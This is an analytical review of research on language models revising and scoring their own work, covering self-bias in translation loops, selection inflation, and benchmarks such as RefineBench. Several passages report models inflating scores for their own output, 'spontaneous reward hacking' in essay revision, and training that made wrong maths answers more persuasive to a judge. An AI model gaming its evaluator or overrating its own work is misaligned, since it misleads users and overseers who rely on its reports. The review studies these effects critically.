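The human check is limited because it used one rater and one language, and the rater compared each translation with a reference that the models never saw. Xu and colleagues chose less common languages because GPT-4 was already close to human level on pairs such as Chinese and English, which left little to refine. The models therefore judged text in a language they handled poorly, and the bias may differ in size for languages they handle well.

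### What the revisions changed

GPT-4's three versions of the sentence about formerly diabetic mice show which kind of edit the loop rewarded. The draft turned four-month-old mice into "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", reversing the course of the disease. The first revision changed the animals to "healthy rats" and "he added" to "he clarified". The second changed "healthy" to "non-diabetic" and "clarified" to "elaborated". None of these edits fixed the real mistakes, but they raised GPT-4's score from −11 to a perfect 0. Since no later version could score higher, the loop could never replace the second revision.

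Xu and colleagues also ran the translations through UniEval, a program trained to rate several qualities of a text separately. Fluency and understandability rose over the rounds for all three closed models, but translation quality did not. This is probably because the critic could judge the English much better than it could check it against the Yoruba. Its list of errors covered grammar and awkward style as well as accuracy, so smoother English would raise the score even if the meaning stayed wrong.

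Xu and colleagues also tested whether models favour text in their own style. Madlad400-10B, a dedicated translation model, translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini each paraphrased the translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but bias rose for all three models after paraphrasing. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in quality that the models scored as an improvement.

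That test doesn't isolate the effect of style. BLEURT measures similarity to a human translation, so a faithful paraphrase in different words can score lower. The models also scored only their own paraphrases. If GPT-4 would have scored Gemini's paraphrases as highly as its own, the cause would be a general preference for fluent English.

### Word lists and maths problems

Refinement helped when the models had to fit about thirty given words into a short text. GPT-3.5-Turbo used every word in about 2% of its first drafts and in about 20% of its texts by the fifth round. GPT-4 started at about 40%. But the models' estimates of their progress rose much faster than the true figures, and real progress stalled after round five.

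GPT-4 initially showed more self-bias than the weaker models on this task. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 looked more biased because it made fewer mistakes: its drafts lacked only a few words, which are easy to overlook, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo's lacked so many that the critic would probably notice some.

With a pass-or-fail score, the acceptance rule keeps any text the critic has passed, because no later version can score higher. Suppose a critic wrongly passes 20% of incomplete texts, judges each version independently, and the refiner never completes any of them. The share of texts wrongly passed, and with it the self-bias, rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.91 after ten rounds, because the critic judges a new version of each failed text in every round. The critic's error rate never changes. This may also be why real progress stalled, since the loop could no longer repair texts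 that the critic had wrongly passed.

Self-bias also rose on 100 competition maths problems. In one variant, the model solved each problem ten more times and took the majority answer. The loop scored the current answer 1 if it matched the majority answer, and otherwise scored it 0 and replaced it with the majority answer. Xu and colleagues treat the rising bias here as evidence that the model favours certain lines of reasoning, but the procedure itself makes a rise almost certain. After the loop adopts the majority answer, the next vote will usually agree with it, so scores approach 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

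### Three sizes of LLaMA2

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of size most cleanly by comparing the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA2 on the Yoruba sentences, since all three are dense models from one family. Self-bias kept growing in the later rounds for the two smaller models but levelled off after round five for the largest. They conclude that larger models resist self-bias better and can assess their own work more accurately.

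The result is suggestive at best. The paper shows it as curves for one language, without a table of values. If the 70-billion-parameter model translated better, then like GPT-4 it had less room to overrate itself. Its bias could also have levelled off because most of its translations had already reached a perfect score. Pairwise tests of self-preference seem to show the opposite effect of size, though they measure a different quantity.

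### Feedback from a tool that knew the answer

Revision did improve translations when the feedback came from InstructScore, a separate program that finds translation errors. InstructScore compared each translation with the human reference and passed on the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. Over five rounds, BLEURT scores rose steadily for all three closed models.

GPT-4 started from the same draft of the sentence about mice. Its first revision described "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", which cut the human rater's deduction from 11 points to 2. The second revision restored the animals' age, and the deduction fell to 1. InstructScore's feedback never included the age of four months, so GPT-4 must have been able to get it from the Yoruba once the error was pointed out. At least in this case, GPT-4 had more trouble finding the error than correcting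 it.

This result is an upper bound on what refinement could gain without a reference translation. The procedure itself has little practical use, because someone who has a reference rarely needs the model's translation. Part of the measured gain may also come from BLEURT and InstructScore comparing the text with the same reference, which would count edits that merely copy its wording as improvements.

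Xu and colleagues say that external feedback reduces self-bias, but in this condition InstructScore supplied the scores as well as the feedback. The lower figure measures InstructScore's error and doesn't show that GPT-4 became a better judge of its own translations.

### How selection inflates a score

A simpler explanation for the growth is the acceptance rule, which tends to keep versions whose scoring errors were in their favour. Suppose a model writes k versions that are equally good on average. Their true quality varies with standard deviation sₜ, the model's scoring errors vary independently with standard deviation sₙ, and both are normally distributed. On top of any constant bias, the winner's score will exceed its true quality by an average of:

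Inflation = eₖ × sₙ² / √(sₙ² + sₜ²)

Here eₖ is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 2.07 for 32. The formula follows because the highest score lies eₖ × √(sₙ² + sₜ²) above the average score, and a fraction sₙ²/(sₙ² + sₜ²) of that lead is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and identifies the effect as what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

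Neither paper applies the formula to Xu and colleagues' data, but the test in which models picked the best of their own samples allows a rough calculation. The table shows the self-bias of the translations that the three open-weight models chose from k attempts at each Yoruba sentence.

| k | eₖ | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
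| 8 | 1.42 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

For LLaMA2-7B, the rise of 12.15 points at k = 32 implies that sₙ²/√(sₙ² + sₜ²) is about 5.9 points. The formula then predicts a bias of 14.8 at k = 4, 17.1 at k = 8 and 19.1 at k = 16. The actual figures rise a little faster and then flatten, as would happen if scores were reaching their limit of zero. For DeepSeekMoE, the same factor is only 1.8 points, and the predictions are all within 0.7 points of the actual figures. The formula fits Mixtral badly, because it predicts a rise of three points between k = 1 and k = 4, but the bias fell. With 100 sentences, some of this mismatch may be chance.

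Scoring errors of this size are plausible on a scale where one major error lowers the score by five points. Selection could therefore explain most of the growth in bias even if the models didn't come to favour their own text more, but it can't explain the bias at k = 1, where the model had nothing to choose from.

In the table, the ranking of the designs also depends on the number of translations per sentence. The two mixture-of-experts models have more self-bias than the dense LLaMA2-7B with one translation, but less with 32. The three models also differ in size, developer and training, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how design affects self-bias.

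The ten-round loop performs the same selection more slowly, because it ends with the highest-scoring of up to eleven versions. For eleven draws, e is 1.59. If GPT-4's versions were equally good and its scoring errors independent, errors with a standard deviation of 4.1 points would produce its whole 6.5-point rise. The sentence about mice suggests that errors this large occur, since GPT-4's score jumped ten points when "healthy" became "non-diabetic". But a model that misreads the Yoruba in the same way every time will repeat much the same error, so selection will raise its score less. The calculation shows that selection could account for the whole rise, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

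The "error" in this formula can be systematic. A fixed bias toward smooth English counts, because it raises the scores of some versions more than others. Selecting by score would then favour smoother versions, which is close to what Xu and colleagues mean by amplification. But this could happen without the bias growing stronger or favouring the model's own text over equally smooth text by someone else.

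Hu and Tang show that the pattern can appear without self-judgement. In their loops, a Qwen model rewrites the instruction it works from, and each rewrite is scored against an answer key on a small set of questions. The loop keeps the best of four rewrites if it scores higher than the current instruction. After 20 rounds with 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, its scores in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

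They also tested a remedy by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average error in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about six points. The remedy has no exact equivalent for Xu and colleagues' loop, because the model's preferences would also affect its scores on any new sentence. Running the loop without the acceptance rule would be more informative. If the model's scores still rose faster than the quality of its translations, selection could not be the reason.

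### Loops without an acceptance rule

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both author and judge to revise 23 personal essays from university applications over five rounds. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and each new version replaced the last regardless of its score. Three people rated every essay using the same rubric.

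With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback stayed close to the human ratings. Both copies were the same model scoring the same essays, so bias toward its own writing can't explain the difference between their scores. The difference apparently came from the judge having the revision history in its context. When the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant.

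Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share the same blind spots because they are the same model. That explanation fits poorly with their control, because the isolated copy of the model should have had those blind spots too. A judge that can see its earlier request for a change, and that the author made the change, may give credit for compliance. Xu and colleagues' critic could not see its earlier requests, so this can't be what raised its scores.

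The inflation was weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays also earned higher human ratings. This agrees with the LLaMA2 result that more capable models do better, but the comparison is between two closed models whose sizes are undisclosed.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured confidence instead of scores, using the probabilities that models gave to their answers. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B multiple-choice questions and had them revise their answers repeatedly. The average gap between confidence and accuracy tended to widen over the rounds. The DeepSeek model became overconfident even under prompts that steadily improved its accuracy. Copying may explain some of this, because each revision prompt contains the previous answer, and a model can easily predict a repeat of that answer with high probability.

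Training on a model's own verdicts gives the clearest evidence that self-bias can really grow. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, without an answer key, to write answers that a judge would pass. On 1,319 school-level maths problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These were new answers to test questions, so the judge had not selected them for their high scores.

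Zhou then froze the original judge and showed it only wrong answers. After one round of training, the share it passed rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion one. The judge was the same before and after, so the wrong answers had become more persuasive. Larger size gave no obvious protection. Accuracy was strangely low for this benchmark, which left the judge more wrong answers than usual to pass, but a control run supports the main conclusion. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's leniency hardly changed.

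### Models from 2025 and 2026

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the 2024 experiment using a recent model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, scored the result from 0 to 100, listed its errors and tried again, producing eight outputs per table. The loop accepted every revision. A program that did not use a language model then scored each output's similarity to a reference table from 0 to 1.

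Average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and barely changed on 272 tables from other kinds of document. Because all eight outputs were recorded, Kim could also calculate what the quality would have been if the loop had returned a different one. The table gives the average change in quality from the first output.

| Output returned | Financial tables | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
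| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest own score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Best available | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, but Gemini's scores were almost no help in finding them. Gemini gave two different outputs the same score in 49% of pairs for the financial tables and 38% for the others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, explains why a judge can do well on ordinary tests and still fail to pick out the best answer. A judge that recognises easy questions will give high scores to good answers and low scores to bad ones across a whole dataset, even if it can't rank several answers to the same question. Kim reports that in Landesberg's experiment, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality overall, but choosing answers by those scores achieved only 21% of the gain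 available from picking the best answer.

Kim's results suggest that self-bias is not the main problem. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored Gemini's outputs for 75 of the financial tables, the outputs they chose were also worse on average than the first output, and not clearly better than a random pick. Using other models as judges did not clearly help, although 75 tables are too few to detect a small difference.

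The rewriting itself caused the decline, not the critic's comments. On 99 tables that Kim ran both with those comments and with only a general request to improve the work, quality fell by the same amount. In a separate run without feedback, telling the model to keep the previous version unless the picture clearly showed an error cut the rate of severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%.

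A stricter acceptance rule helped little. Kim simulated loops that replace an output only if the new score is higher by a set margin. On the financial tables, every margin either lowered average quality or rejected every revision. On the other documents, a margin of 20 points recovered 44.5% of the possible gain, but Kim picked that margin after seeing the results.

Some of the measured harm reflects the benchmark's conventions. In one example, Gemini's critic flagged a section label for being in an ordinary cell, and the refiner turned it into a heading across the full width of the table. A reader might prefer the heading, but the reference had an ordinary cell, so the score fell. Kim also tried five other models as generators on 100 tables each. The loop raised the score by about 0.09 for a model with poor first outputs and lowered it by about 0.06 for one with good first outputs, as the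 break-even point predicts.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports a similar decline on reasoning problems. GPT-OSS-20B loses accuracy as it repeatedly revises its answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts keeps improving. This model is one of the worse cases, since it was among those most easily misled by errors in earlier drafts. The result doesn't show how the model would have scored its own answers.

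Newer models still overrate their own work in less common languages. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 score one another's translations into English from four such languages. Each model ranked its own translations first on average. On Chinese, all three gave nearly every translation close to full marks and favored their own only negligibly. These rankings compare each model with the other models, not with the true quality of its work, and no model revised its translations. The results support the suspicion that the large biases found in 2024 were due in large part to the choice of languages, but they can't show whether a current model's self-bias would still grow over ten rounds of revision.

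## Benchmarks of revision in closed and open-weight models

A model can overrate its revisions and still improve its answers. Benchmarks of revision therefore compare a model's final answers with its first ones instead of relying on the model's own scores. On this measure, most models gain little or nothing from unguided refinement, while guided refinement greatly helps all but the weakest. Closed models do better on average in both modes, but with so many exceptions that whether a model is closed or open-weight predicts little on its own.

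### The dispute of 2023

The first results on unguided refinement conflicted. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points for three OpenAI models across seven tasks, but gains of at most 0.2 points on maths. The largest gain was for GPT-4's dialogue replies, whose score rose 49.2 points with refinement, from 25.4 to 74.6. The two dialogue scores for each model add up to 100, so they are evidently the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. On this scale, revisions that were always slightly better would gain 100 points. The 20-point average combines these margins with shares of problems solved, so it is a poor measure of how much the answers improved.

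Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision made reasoning worse. They tested four models on school-level maths and multiple-choice common-sense questions, with up to two rounds of revision. In some runs, following earlier studies, they used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. In the others, the model had to decide whether to change its answer.

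| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, key stops the loop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | maths | 91.5 | not tested | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | common sense | 84.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | maths | 62.0 | not tested | 36.5 |
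| Llama-2-70B | common sense | 64.0 | not tested | 36.5 |

With the answer key, the loop never revises a right answer, so the harm rate is zero and accuracy can't fall, even if the model guesses again at random. Without the key, every model in the table lost accuracy, but GPT-4-Turbo's losses could easily be chance. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to three questions on one test and two on another. Llama-2-70B, the only open-weight model, lost 25.5 points on maths. Some of that loss depended on the wording of the prompt, since its accuracy after one round was 43.5% with one feedback prompt and 58.0% with another.

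Prompts also explain part of Madaan and colleagues' success. In one of their tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. This gain came from clarifying the task, because the prompt for the first draft didn't clearly ask for all the words, while the feedback listed the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues explicitly asked for all the words in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of them, and the original refinement step lowered coverage to 75.1%.

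Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and traced the conflicting results to differences in test conditions. They argue that a fair test must give the generator every instruction and tool that could have improved the first draft. Many studies that reported success failed this requirement or used the answer key. Some of Madaan and colleagues' prompts for first drafts included worked examples with the wrong labels. After setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful unguided refinement on general tasks.

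"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" found no earlier work showing that models can correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. The survey also found that refinement works with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and with models trained on large sets of corrections.

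Many studies also make an unfair comparison, because they give the revised answer more computation than its competitor. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of ChatGPT with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on maths and the vote 88.2%. But extra attempts don't explain all of the early gains. Madaan and colleagues asked people to compare one refined ChatGPT output with four unrefined samples, and they still preferred the refined one over all four. Refinement therefore probably did help on matters of taste in 2023, even though it failed on reasoning.

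### Open-weight models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues had little success with the one open-weight model they tried, Vicuna-13B. It often couldn't write feedback in the required format, and when they supplied good feedback, it tended to repeat its answer or invent a conversation. In *Democratizing LLMs*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2023) got the same model to improve its answers by replacing the task-specific examples with plain, general instructions to criticise and revise, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to format.

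One study tested five open-weight models with one round of revision on 80 prompts, including writing, role play, coding and maths. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10 alongside an answer from ChatGPT. The scores below are percentages of ChatGPT's.

| Model | First answer | Revised answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airoboros 7B | 86.2 | 85.3 | −0.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.3 | 99.8 | +10.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.5 | 101.7 | +7.2 |
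| GPT4X-Alpasta 30B | 92.7 | 102.6 | +9.9 |
| Guanaco 65B | 98.2 | 103.5 | +5.2 |

Shashidhar and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.2%, but that figure matches the average of only the four models that improved. Including Airoboros, which got worse, lowers it to 6.4 points. The results also don't show a clear effect of size, because the two 7-billion-parameter models differ from each other by more than any two sizes do.

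The choice of GPT-4 as grader matters more. It wasn't grading its own text, so self-bias can't explain the gains, but the revised answers tended to be longer, and a grader that favours detail would score them higher. The gains were largest on open-ended prompts. On maths, where extra detail is less likely to help, four of the five models got worse, although the weights in the overall averages imply that this category had only three prompts. On coding, the three smallest models got worse and the two largest improved. Shashidhar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time. That supports using it to grade ordinary answers, but doesn't specifically cover longer rewrites of the same answer.

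Their claim that Vicuna-13B outperforms ChatGPT after refinement also compares Vicuna's revised answers with ChatGPT's unrevised ones. The prompt they print for first answers tells the model to improve an existing response, though none exists yet. If they used that wording, it may have made some of the first answers worse.

### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of closed and open-weight models. It tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including maths (32% of the problems), the humanities and social sciences (19%) and law (14%). Many of the problems come from university essay papers and the California bar exam, so the benchmark covers long written answers as well as short ones that are either right or wrong.

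Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers edited them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the questions and judged 96.1% appropriate. GPT-4.1 applies the checklist to each answer, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every question.

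A model writes a first answer and can revise it four times. In the unguided mode, it gets no feedback and decides when to stop. In the guided mode, it receives the checklist items that its last answer failed. The table gives average pass rates, calculated from the results for individual models. "Reasoning" models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Group | Models | First answer | Fifth, unguided | Fifth, guided |
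|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, reasoning | 11 | 19.5% | 20.7% | 93.5% |
| Open-weight, reasoning | 10 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 62.0% |
| Closed, other | 5 | 12.4% | 11.5% | 75.3% |
| Open-weight, other | 8 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 67.4% |

On average, only the closed reasoning models gained from unguided refinement, and by just 1.2 points. The other closed models lost slightly more than the open-weight ones, so being closed was no advantage by itself. Results also varied widely within each group.

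| Model | Access | First answer | Fifth, unguided | Fifth, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | open | 20.9% | 19.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | open | 19.2% | 18.7% | 72.7% |
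| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 8.5% | 8.6% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest unguided score, 31.3%, after a gain of 1.8 points, or a net gain of about 18 problems out of the 705 it had failed. DeepSeek-R1's reported loss of 0.1 points is about one problem in a thousand, so it is better described as no change. The strict pass rule makes small improvements hard to see in weak models. If a model satisfied each of ten items independently 65% of the time, it would pass 1.3% of problems, and raising the 65% to 70% would lift that only to 2.8%. The smallest models may therefore have improved in ways their unguided scores don't show.

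Lee and colleagues state that closed models and open-weight models above 70 billion parameters reach near-perfect scores with guidance. Their results support this mainly for closed models. Ten of the 16 closed models passed 90%, compared with only one, DeepSeek-R1, of the eight open-weight models with at least 70 billion total parameters. Llama 3.1 405B scored below the 70B version, and both scored far below an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Size mattered more among very small models. The Qwen versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 reached 22.7% with 1.5 billion parameters, 44.8% with 7 billion and 57.6% with 32 billion.

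GPT-5's score of 79.0% with guidance is odd, since only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher without guidance. A limit of 10,000 tokens may have cut some of GPT-5's answers short, although the same limit applied to Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 98.4%. The grader, GPT-4.1, could also have affected the comparison because it graded its own answers. Its first answers scored higher than those of o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Self-bias may have contributed to this, though yes/no questions probably leave less room for it than an open-ended score.

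To find out why unguided refinement failed, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist after their first answer, without telling them which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 4.6% to 48.2%. The researchers conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. When models received only half of the checklist, they fixed the listed items but made little progress on the rest.

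This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the word-list task. The models saw the checklist only from the second answer onwards. Had they seen it at the start, their first answers might have been much better, which would have reduced the apparent gain from revision. A model may fail an item because it overlooked a fault, or because it didn't know the grader wanted that point.

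Results also varied by domain. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Law makes up 14% of the benchmark, so it contributed about half of Claude's overall gain of 2.1 points. Bar-exam essays probably suit revision because a second pass can add a missed issue without changing the rest of the essay. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern, improving on maths and statistics but not on law.

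Reasoning models may also do much of their revising before giving a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 often checked and corrected itself while working on its first answer, but in later rounds its reasoning was 69.7% shorter and mostly confirmed that the existing answer was consistent. More reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers but did not make its later revisions much more useful. Most models stopped around the third or fourth round, even though the great majority of their answers still failed.

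Unguided refinement can still help on harder maths. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13.4 points on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, but 0.8 on *RefineBench*. The AIME gain is encouraging but imprecise, since it amounts to about four of the 30 problems. It shows that Huang and colleagues' result shouldn't be generalised to all reasoning by all later models.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

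Stronger models usually seem better at revising, judging by their scores on guided refinement. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports the opposite for unguided refinement, which it calls the accuracy-correction paradox. In that study, three models attempted the same 500 school-level maths problems, and each then tried to correct its wrong answers.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Corrected in one attempt | Recognised as wrong |
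|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 17 (56.7%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 137 (81.5%) |

The difference could be due to chance. The two weaker models together corrected 28% of their errors. If DeepSeek-Chat's true rate were also 28%, it would correct five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight.

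Even if the difference is real, it may only reflect the difficulty of the questions, since DeepSeek-Chat got 6% of the problems wrong and GPT-3.5 got a third wrong. The paper neither compares the models on questions they all got wrong nor has each model correct the same faulty solutions, either of which would be a fair test.

The paper cites error types as evidence that stronger models make deeper errors: 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. But each of the three models classified its own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its errors when asked. DeepSeek-Chat's shares for the three types of error (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from 30 errors. They match four, three and two out of nine, so the classification probably covers fewer than a third of its errors.

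Other data give no consistent support for the paradox. Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key allow a similar calculation, because the loop stopped at right answers, so any gain must come from repaired errors. On maths, GPT-3.5 repaired 35% of its errors and GPT-4 repaired four of nine. On common sense, GPT-3.5 repaired 57% and GPT-4 repaired 19%. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, GPT-3.5 repaired 4% and GPT-4 repaired 20%. These comparisons have the same problem with difficulty, but the stronger model still repaired a larger share of its errors on two of the three.

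*RefineBench* reduces the problem because every model failed most of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro initially failed 705 problems and Llama 3.1 70B failed 953, so Llama also failed at least 658 (93%) of the problems Gemini failed. On these largely shared failures, Gemini, the stronger model, gained 1.8 points without guidance, while Llama lost 0.1. These are net changes, not recovery rates, but they don't suggest that weaker models recover more.

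The maths experiment shows that a model can correct an answer without recognising it as wrong. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it recognised, presumably by solving the problem again. With up to three rounds, it corrected 61% of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 68%, while DeepSeek-Chat corrected only 20%. Since the experiment included only wrong answers, changing an answer could not lower a model's score. In ordinary use, the same kind of revision would also make some right answers wrong, as happened in Huang and colleagues' runs without the answer key.

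Hints about where the error was had mixed effects. DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without, although the paper concludes that hints hurt every model. The two weaker models did worse with hints, with GPT-3.5 falling from 45 corrections to 26. The models had generated the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) found that models could correct their reasoning when given the true location of the error, so the decline is more likely due to poor hints than to hints in general.

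### Whether models carry out exact feedback

Failures in guided refinement can come from vague or incomplete feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this possibility by using rules that a program can check perfectly. In its exact-length task, a model must write a text of a set length, between 10 and 500 words, that includes several required words or phrases. After each draft, the program reports the current length, how many words to add or remove, and any required words or phrases that are missing. The model gets up to eight revisions.

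A second task sets rules about specific words, such as which word must end a sentence. A third fixes the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence. Each task has 480 cases. The table shows success rates for 12 of the 19 models.

| Model | Access | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Word rules, final | Sentence rules, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
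| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | closed | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 0.8% | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | open | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
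| Qwen3 30B-A3B | open | 1.9% | 15.4% | 30.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | open | 1.9% | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | open | 1.3% | 7.1% | 29.8% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | open | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest closed models now follow exact feedback almost perfectly, at least on these tasks. On the exact-length task, nearly all of their success came from revision, since few of their first drafts had the right number of words. Jiang and colleagues report higher averages for models they reached through a service than for those they ran themselves, but the first group includes two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so this isn't a comparison of closed with open-weight models.

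The main surprise is that Llama 3.1 8B far outperformed Qwen3 32B on exact length. Better first drafts don't explain the gap. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised the same 240 drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen on 15.8%. Yet on *RefineBench*, the same Llama model reached only 30.1% with guidance, while Qwen3 32B reached 76.0%. Revising text to an exact length is evidently a different skill from repairing a legal argument. The program that checks length also doesn't measure the quality of the text, so a model can succeed by padding it.

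In 84.8% of the failed exact-length attempts, the model repeated an entire earlier draft verbatim, even though the program had told it exactly what was wrong. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed attempts for up to 24 more revisions, only 12 succeeded.

In exact-length attempts where the models were repeating themselves, deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation, while keeping the latest draft and its feedback, made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, respectively. The old drafts were part of the reason the models repeated themselves, but writing something new was rarely enough to meet the target.

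The Qwen3 models give the clearest evidence about size, because they belong to one family and started from almost the same low success rate on exact length. Final success rose steadily from 1.5% for the dense model with 1.7 billion parameters to 30.0% for the one with 32 billion. The accuracy of individual edits didn't improve as steadily. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand.

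Qwen3 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with about 30 billion total parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It performed like the dense 14-billion-parameter model on exact length and like the dense 4-billion-parameter model on the word rules. In a separate test of single edits, its median change in length was zero for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

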